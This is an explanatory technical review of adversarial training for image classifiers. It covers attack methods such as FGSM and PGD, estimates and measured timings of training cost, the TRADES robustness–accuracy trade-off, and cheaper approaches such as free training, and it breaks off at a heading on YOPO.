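# The computational cost of adversarial training and which robustness and fairness methods it leaves practical

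## What adversarial training does and why it multiplies training cost

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs that somebody has altered to fool it. Before each update of the model, the training program searches for small changes to the training inputs that cause the model to make errors. It then updates the model on the changed inputs. Researchers have proposed many other defences since adversarial attacks on deep networks became widely known in 2013, but stronger attacks soon defeated many of them. Adversarial training has held up better than most, but the search makes it slow. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) reports that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the number of search steps.

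### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$ (a list of pixel values) and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. It is close to zero when the network assigns high confidence to the right class and large when it assigns high confidence to a wrong one. Training means finding weights that make the average loss small.

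Training reduces the loss in small steps. In each step, the program runs a batch of images, say 128, through the network layer by layer to compute the loss. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse order, using the chain rule to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The program then moves every weight slightly against its gradient. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one full run through the training set is called an epoch.

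The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it computes two gradients at each layer. A typical layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $z = Wa$. Given the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $z$, the backward pass computes $W^\top g$, which the layer below needs to continue backpropagation, and $g a^\top$, the gradient for the weights. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication.

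Backpropagating through every layer to the pixels gives $\nabla_x L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An attacker uses this gradient, which ordinary training does not need.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so that the model gets it wrong. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel separately. The usual value on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which means no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. People rarely notice changes of that size, but they sharply reduce the accuracy of undefended networks. Shafahi and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network that classified 95% of unaltered test images correctly, but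 none of the images after they were attacked.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence the form it still has. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. They proposed to minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

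Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\delta_i$ is the change to its $i$-th pixel value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the most damaging change, and the defender solves the outer minimum to find weights for which even that change does little harm.

This formula is appealing because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change to that image can fool the network, however an attacker searches for one. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, because the loss as a function of $\delta$ has many separate peaks. Training therefore relies on an attack that finds a fairly high peak, and the strength of that attack limits how robust the network becomes.

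### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest attack treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Given that no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

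This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The approximation also roughly explains why tiny changes do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and FGSM changes each one slightly in the direction that should increase the loss, so the small effects add up.

Real networks are not straight lines, though. The gradient changes as the image moves, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

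$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)\big)\Big), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The starting point $\delta_0$ is usually random. PGD-$K$ runs $K$ steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is common practice on CIFAR-10.

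Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum loss. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. The evidence is experimental and comes from two small datasets, and they grant that isolated points with higher loss could exist, but it is the main reason PGD became the default.

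With these pieces, one step of adversarial training looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting change $\delta_0$ within the budget.
3. Repeat $K$ times, with the weights held still: run a forward pass on $x + \delta_t$, run a backward pass down to the pixels, and apply the PGD update.
4. Run a forward pass on the final $x + \delta_K$ and a backward pass to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary SGD, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_K), y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

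Step 4 is ordinary training on unusual images. All of the extra cost sits in step 3. And in the standard method the program throws the attack away afterwards: when the same image comes round in the next epoch, the weights have changed, and the search starts again from a fresh random point. (Methods that reuse gradients go after exactly this waste.)

### Counting the cost

The simplest way to estimate the extra computation is to count gradient computations and assume they all take the same amount of work. An ordinary training step needs one, and a PGD-$K$ step needs $K$ for the attack and one more to update the weights, so adversarial training should take $K+1$ times as much computation. Shafahi and colleagues count this way. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) leaves out the gradient for the weight update and gives a factor of $K$. For PGD-10, the factor is 11 by the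 first count and 10 by the second.

Both figures are somewhat too high, because the gradient computations are not in fact equal. The attack never touches the weights, so it can skip the half of the backward pass that produces weight gradients. In the units from above, an attack step costs 2 (one forward pass and half a backward pass) where an ordinary training step costs 3. A PGD-$K$ training step therefore costs $2K + 3$ units, and the ratio to ordinary training is

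$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}.$$

For PGD-10, this gives 23 units against 3 for ordinary training, or about 7.7 times the compute. Training with a one-step attack takes 5/3, or about 1.7 times, as much compute as ordinary training, slightly less than the two ordinary epochs that Wong and colleagues estimate. PGD-20 takes 14.3 times as much and PGD-40 takes 27.7 times as much.

These units also apply beyond images. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) bases its estimates for language models that classify text on the same proportions. A forward pass of $D$ tokens through a model with $N$ weights takes about $2ND$ operations, a backward pass to the inputs alone takes another $2ND$, and a full training pass takes $6ND$.

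Bartoldson and colleagues report a higher figure for the same ten steps. They ran an operation counter on their training loop and found that one adversarial iteration takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, or 9 times an ordinary iteration. The difference from 23 comes from their loss function, not their attack. They use TRADES, a loss that also compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one, so both images have to go through the network. The ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20 forward passes, and the attack also needs one forward pass on the clean image for comparison. Computing the final loss takes two more, one for each image, and the backward pass through both takes the equivalent of four. They add that reusing the clean output would remove one forward pass and lower the ratio to about 8.7. The ratios of 7.7 and 9 for PGD-10 are therefore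 both correct, but for different losses.

### Measured training times

Counts of arithmetic are one thing and hours on a machine are another. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training with 1 to 40 steps, as a yardstick for a method of their own that does without the attack. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one consumer graphics processor (GPU), and found that the time per epoch is very nearly a straight line:

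$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \ \text{seconds}.$$

The fixed 5.4 seconds is the time an ordinary epoch takes. Each attack step adds 2.65 seconds, or 0.49 of an ordinary epoch, which is less than the 0.67 the unit count predicts and the 1 the cruder count predicts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report a much wider gap in *Ignition Phase* (2025). On a ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized image network, an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch of PGD-20 training took 123.85 seconds. The ratio is 6.4, less than half the 14.3 that the unit count gives.

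| Measurement | Steps $K$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Measured ratio | $(2K+3)/3$ | $K+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 10 | 5.4 s per epoch | 32.3 s per epoch | 6.0 | 7.7 | 11 |
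| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 20 | 19.25 s per epoch | 123.85 s per epoch | 6.4 | 14.3 | 21 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 5.4 s per epoch | 110.5 s per epoch | 20.5 | 27.7 | 41 |

The $K+1$ rule overestimates the slowdown in every row. The most likely explanation is that an ordinary epoch includes a good deal of work besides forward and backward passes, though this is an inference, since none of these researchers broke down their timings. The program has to load images, crop and flip them, copy them to the processor and update the weights once per batch, whether or not it attacks the batch. This overhead takes up a larger share of ordinary training time than of adversarial training time, so the ratio between them shrinks. If the unit count is otherwise correct, Johnson and Rim's numbers imply an overhead of about 1.4 seconds in an ordinary epoch of 5.4 seconds. The numbers from Wang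 and colleagues imply more than 11 seconds out of 19, which is large enough that something else may also be contributing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* provides some independent support for the general idea in its language-model experiments. On one of two models, an attack that required less computation saved less time than expected from the operation count, which the paper attributes to fixed overheads such as starting operations on the GPU, synchronising them and moving data through memory.

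The 2019 timings fall below $K+1$ but above the unit count, so they match neither formula. On CIFAR-100, each attack step added 621 minutes, or 0.77 of an ordinary run, in both the two-step and seven-step cases. One possible reason, again an inference, is that the software computed weight gradients during the attack and then discarded them, which would make an attack step take nearly as long as a training step. A team can estimate its own multiplier more reliably by timing a few batches with and without the attack than by using either formula.

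### Why more hardware helps only so far, and what else adds to the bill

A team can spread the images in a batch over several GPUs because they do not depend on one another, but the $K$ attack steps must run in order. Step $t+1$ needs the gradient at $x + \delta_t$, and $\delta_t$ does not exist until step $t$ has finished. Johnson and Rim point out that this is true of PGD in general, and that no rearrangement of the work lets the steps run in parallel. The attack on the next batch cannot start early either, because it must target the updated weights. Training for 100 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes about 39,000 weight updates. With PGD-10, that requires some 430,000 forward-and-backward passes, one after another, however many processors the team has.

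The extra attack steps take more time but not more memory, because the program can discard the intermediate results of each step before starting the next. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with FGSM and with PGD. PGD took 6,954 seconds and FGSM took 1,996, but PGD's peak memory was slightly lower, at 1.30 gigabytes compared with 1.39. Updating fewer weights saves little time. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), an adversarial training step on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, took 1.118 seconds when the program updated all the weights and 1.114 seconds when it updated only a selected few, because it computed all the gradients in both cases.

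Choosing a model's settings usually takes many training runs, which multiplies the extra computation of adversarial training. Adversarial training also adds settings, such as the number and size of the attack steps and the share of attacked images in each batch, and it may need different values for the settings it shares with ordinary training. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) studied models trained first ordinarily and then adversarially. Choosing the learning rate, momentum and batch size separately for the two phases increased the search from 320 combinations to 2,560, and each adversarial run took up to seven times as much computation as an ordinary one. The full study covered 19,208 configurations and used about 50,000 GPU hours.

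The larger search for separate settings reduced error by up to 80% on clean images and 43% on attacked ones, but those are the most favourable cases. On average, the best separate settings reduced error by 9% on clean images and 5% on attacked ones compared with the best shared settings. A team with a limited budget could reasonably keep the shared settings and use the hours elsewhere.

Repeat runs also add to the training time. Results vary with the random starting weights, so careful studies do several runs. Pan and Yao ran every method three times, and Johnson and Rim kept the best of 25 initialisations for their own model. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that one run of PGD-style training takes about 1 hour 22 minutes for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with one GH200, a current data-centre processor. At that rate, three runs take about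 four hours and 25 take about a day and a half. These times are manageable, but CIFAR-10 is a very small dataset by present standards.

Model size is the remaining factor. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. They argue that the boundary between classes has to bend around the whole box of permitted changes to each image, not just the image itself. Adversarial training therefore multiplies the computation of a larger network. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that needed 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million full-sized photographs. The extra computation is needed only during training, and a trained robust network classifies an image with the same amount of computation as an ordinary network of the same design.

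### Measures of robustness and fairness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and the figure means very little unless both are stated. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of zero against PGD-20, while the PGD-7 model had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of about 46%. The PGD-7 model took seven times as long to train, lost eight points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Johnson and Rim write that adversarial examples remain a problem because the known defence is expensive, not because there is no defence, which seems to overstate how well the defence works.

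Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, since someone may find a better attack. Most researchers therefore now report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks with fixed settings. It includes two refined versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, and one that alters random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. When Johnson and Rim attacked an undefended MNIST network with 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps, they fooled it on about 10% of the test images, while AutoAttack fooled it on 28% with the same budget. The gap is usually much smaller on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for most of their measurements because it came within about one percentage point of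 AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation.

Fairness is a separate property from robustness, and it matters when a classifier makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. A protected attribute $A$ is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not depend. Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is equal across groups. If the statistic is the rate of positive decisions, then $P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid A = a)$ must be the same for every group $a$, where $\hat{y} = 1$ is a positive decision. Other versions compare error rates. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar predictions, so someone has to define "similar". A bank that lends to both sexes at equal rates satisfies group fairness on that statistic, but it still violates individual fairness if it treats two nearly identical applicants differently. Individual fairness somewhat resembles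 robustness, since both require that the output not change when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Group fairness does not resemble robustness, and checking it takes one forward pass per person and a record of the protected attribute.

Adversarial debiasing uses "adversarial" in a different sense. It trains a predictor against a second network that tries to recover the protected attribute. The extra computation comes from training that second network, not from altering inputs within a budget $\varepsilon$, so the multipliers for PGD do not apply.

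## The case for paying for strong attacks during training

The easiest way to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs is to use a weaker attack, with one gradient step instead of ten. Researchers who favour strong attacks argue that the extra steps produce the robustness, so a defence trained without them won't work. A model learns to resist the changes it meets during training, so if the training attack misses the most damaging ones, the model remains vulnerable to an attacker who searches harder.

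### Single-step training on ImageNet

The first large trial of a cheap attack supports this view. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, on ImageNet. They used 50 machines and attacked half of the images in each batch. Their attack took one step towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considered least likely for the image:

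$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y_{LL})\big).$$

They drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. They tested the network against single-step attacks and against attacks that took ten smaller steps within the same limit.

| Attack at test time, budget 8/255 | Ordinary network | Single-step training |
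|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defended network was nearly as accurate against the single-step attack as on clean images. A ten-step attack that also targeted the least likely class reduced its accuracy to 3%, and against the other ten-step attack it was slightly less accurate than the undefended network.

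Kurakin and colleagues also found that single-step tests can give implausibly good results. A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, always by the same simple rule. The network had apparently learned to identify the label from the pattern of changes, an effect they called label leaking. It disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and also when the attack took several steps, presumably because the changes were then less predictable. The network in the table trained on an attack that does not use the correct label, so leaking is unlikely to explain why it failed against ten steps.

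They also tried multi-step training, but it took a lot of compute, reduced clean accuracy and produced no robustness. They suggested that it might need much larger models. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights has to prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with 13% for the multi-step attack towards the least likely class. Single-step training therefore gives some protection against such attackers, though examples from the other multi-step attack transferred 46% of the time.

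### Why multi-step training worked for Mądry and colleagues

Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on smaller images, and they also gave a mathematical reason for using a strong attack. Write $\varphi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image, the inner maximum of their min-max formula. Training has to reduce $\varphi$, so it needs the gradient of a maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, makes this easy under suitable smoothness conditions. If $\delta^*$ is the single most damaging change, then

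$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y\big).$$

The program can find $\delta^*$, the most damaging change, hold it fixed and run an ordinary backward pass. The theorem justifies this only for $\delta^*$. If a weak attack returns some other $\delta$, the update reduces the loss at that point but may not reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for real networks trained with PGD, because the networks don't satisfy the smoothness conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

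On CIFAR-10, FGSM training at a budget of 8/255 failed much as single-step training had failed on ImageNet. The networks overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD because the loss is often close to linear over short distances, so one step finds nearly the same changes as several steps.

The experiments also linked a network's size to how strong an attack it could train against. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its width, and they compared a CIFAR-10 network with a version ten times as wide. The smallest networks, when trained against PGD, learned to give the same answer for every image, although they could classify accurately after ordinary training. The worst-case loss fell as the networks grew. This fits the suggestion that Kurakin's multi-step attempt failed because the model was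 too small, but nobody tested that explanation directly.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Its accuracy fell by about ten points from one step to twenty, while the ImageNet network trained with a single-step attack had lost more than seventy points between one step and ten. On MNIST, with a much larger perturbation budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts.

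### The attacks of 2018

These results might still have come from attacks too weak to expose the problem, as had happened with other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them.

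Some of these defences pass the image through a clean-up function $g$ before classifying it. If $g$ has no usable derivative, PGD has no gradient to follow. But a clean-up function should leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$ and its derivative should be close to 1. The attacker can therefore run $g$ normally in the forward pass and replace it with the identity function in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to fool the classifier.

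With this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the seven were presented as robust on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. When used on their own, these four kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for the model from Mądry and colleagues at the same budget.

The only other defence without obfuscated gradients was also a form of adversarial training, but it needed less computation. It generated multi-step examples once, on a first model, then trained a second model on those examples, adding only single-step attacks. It kept 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget. Other differences between the methods may have contributed to the gap, but supporters of strong attacks would expect it.

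Surviving these attacks is good evidence that multi-step training works, though it doesn't rule out a better attack. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against attacks under one constraint, such as a cap on the change to each pixel, gives only limited protection against attacks under another, such as a cap on the total change to the image.

### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, PGD-7 training costs about eight points of clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some loss of this kind may be unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computation. They construct an artificial task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, in which each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

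$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but the average of all 10,000 gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Reversing the sign of the strong feature $x_1$ would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

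Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

This is because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class. After the attack, 95% of the inputs from class $+1$ have $x_1 = +1$ and weak features typical of class $-1$. The 5% of clean inputs from class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong look the same. A classifier can't tell these two groups apart, so the fraction it gets right in one group equals the fraction it gets wrong in the other. If it may misclassify only 1% of clean inputs, it can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, and therefore at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%. The remaining attacked inputs look like typical members of class $-1$, and getting those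 right would reduce clean accuracy far more.

This argument assumes that photographs resemble the artificial task, which they may not. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples by the paper's definition. In a two-feature version of the task, the attacker takes an input whose strong feature already points to the wrong class and shifts the other feature to match, so it is reasonable for a classifier to change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in real image datasets, pictures from different classes that are similar enough to confuse are so rare that they don't appear in the test sets. It concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, which would mean that current training methods cause it.

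The objections seem right about the limits of the theory, but a team training a model today still has to use those methods. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on MNIST, because attacked images act as extra data. It reduced clean accuracy when they used the full datasets.

### TRADES and its weight β

TRADES gives the defender some control over the exchange. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. One is ordinary error on clean images. The other, boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the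 Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), adapted slightly, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of class probabilities that the network assigns to $x$, and the KL divergence measures how much two such sets differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct.

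The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises changing the answer under attack relative to being wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as $1/\lambda$, illustrate this with points on a line whose labels alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. With $\beta$ near zero, training favours the classifier that follows the stripes, which is always right on clean points and always wrong under attack, since the next stripe is never more than $\varepsilon$ away. With a very large $\beta$, training favours a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and is right half the time, with or without an attack.

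On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with several values of $\beta$ and attacked it with PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase, from 0.1 to 1, raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. The last, from 2 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy.

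With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for the model from Mądry and colleagues. The advantage was much smaller in the later paper *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), where ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 scored 49.4% under AutoAttack with TRADES and 48.7% with ordinary PGD training. TRADES also doesn't reduce the computation needed, since changing $\beta$ leaves the number of attack steps the same.

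### From ImageNet to a billion web images

Multi-step training eventually worked on ImageNet, though Kannan and colleagues needed 53 P100 GPUs and Xie and colleagues needed 128 V100s. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) later found that small changes to the architecture made a significant difference, especially replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutions (filters that slide across the image). The choice of network can matter a great deal. In the *EasyRobust* (2025) benchmark, the old VGG13 design reached only 23.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the usual budget on ImageNet. By 2023 the best models, with about 200 million weights, had reached nearly 60%.

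Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went much further with a method they call AdvXL. They trained their largest model, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, on DataComp-1B, a collection of some 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. The network therefore learned to match each image with its caption, and the attack altered the pixels to break the match. The model reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 11 points above the previous best. It also beat the best earlier results by about 13 points against two kinds of limit on the attack that were not used in its training.

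The training used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. Wang and colleagues estimate that using strong attacks on full-sized images throughout would have raised that to about 250 times. They avoided this by splitting training into stages. The model first trained on 5.12 billion image samples at 84 by 84 pixels, with a two-step attack. The later stages used a three-step attack, on 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. Smaller images take less computation because a transformer cuts each image into patches, and its computation grows with the number of patches. Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the patches.

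This result depended on more data as well as more computation. When Wang and colleagues trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.28 million images, moving to a larger transformer more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by only 0.2 points. The same change raised it by 2.2 points on a dataset about ten times as large. A follow-up paper, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), added generated images and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, only half a point above the earlier result. On CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget is twice as large, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% using scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from model size and data.

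AdvXL is the strongest evidence for large-scale adversarial training, but its smaller experiments weaken the case for using strong attacks throughout training. Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized transformer on ImageNet with different attacks in the long first stage, then finished each run with the same short stage of three-step training on full-sized images. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step or three, although three steps took twice the computation. The short final stage mattered much more, since robust accuracy was only 39.3% without it. Even in that stage, a one-step attack gave 50.6% robust accuracy, about two points less than a three-step attack, and two points more clean accuracy.

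The small budget may explain part of this, because a single step probably comes closer to the worst case at 4/255, as Mądry and colleagues observed for small budgets on other datasets. At larger budgets, models trained with single-step attacks can still suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

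## The case that most of the cost can be removed

Other researchers agree that a network has to train on attacked images, but they attribute most of the extra computation to a wasteful way of producing them. Standard PGD training uses each gradient only to move the pixels one small step. It runs every attack step through the whole network and uses as much computation on easy images as on hard ones. The original CIFAR-10 code also trained for 205 epochs. A team can change any of these practices and still train on attacked images.

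### Free training

Shafahi and colleagues began with the discarded gradients. To find the gradient for the first layer's weights, the program already has to work backwards through all the later layers. One more multiplication at the first layer gives the gradient for the pixels, so a single backward pass can supply both gradients for little more than the price of one. Their method, "free" adversarial training, works like this:

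1. Draw a batch of images and add the current change $\delta$, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both $\nabla_\theta L$ and $\nabla_x L$.
3. Use $\nabla_\theta L$ to update the weights, and use $\nabla_x L$ to update the change: $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had $m$ passes. Then draw the next batch and keep $\delta$ as its starting point.

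Each image gets $m$ attack steps in a row, as it would under PGD. Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 8$, a 200-epoch run goes through the data 25 times.

This has two drawbacks. The weights change between attack steps, so each step uses a gradient that is slightly out of date. The network also trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, which could undo what it learned from other batches. Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by training networks on repeated clean batches. Clean accuracy dropped sharply for large $m$, but at $m = 16$ on CIFAR-10 it was still above the PGD-7 model's 87%.

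| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 min |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 min |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 min |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 min |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 min |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |

With $m = 8$, free training took five minutes longer than ordinary training and about a seventh as long as PGD-7. The resulting network was one point more robust than the PGD-7 network, with about one point less clean accuracy. Later CIFAR-10 models have done far better under harder tests, so these scores are now useful mainly for comparing the methods.

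Free training did less well on ImageNet. It made training possible in about two days on one workstation with four GPUs, instead of on a large cluster. But against perturbations of up to 4/255, a free-trained ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy after 3,016 minutes of training, while one trained with only two PGD steps reached 36.3% after 10,435 minutes and was also four points more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues point out that free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly closes the robustness gap. That takes about 7,200 minutes, 2.4 times as long as for the ResNet-50, so more than half of the time saved is lost. The larger network also needs more computation at inference.

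### YOPO

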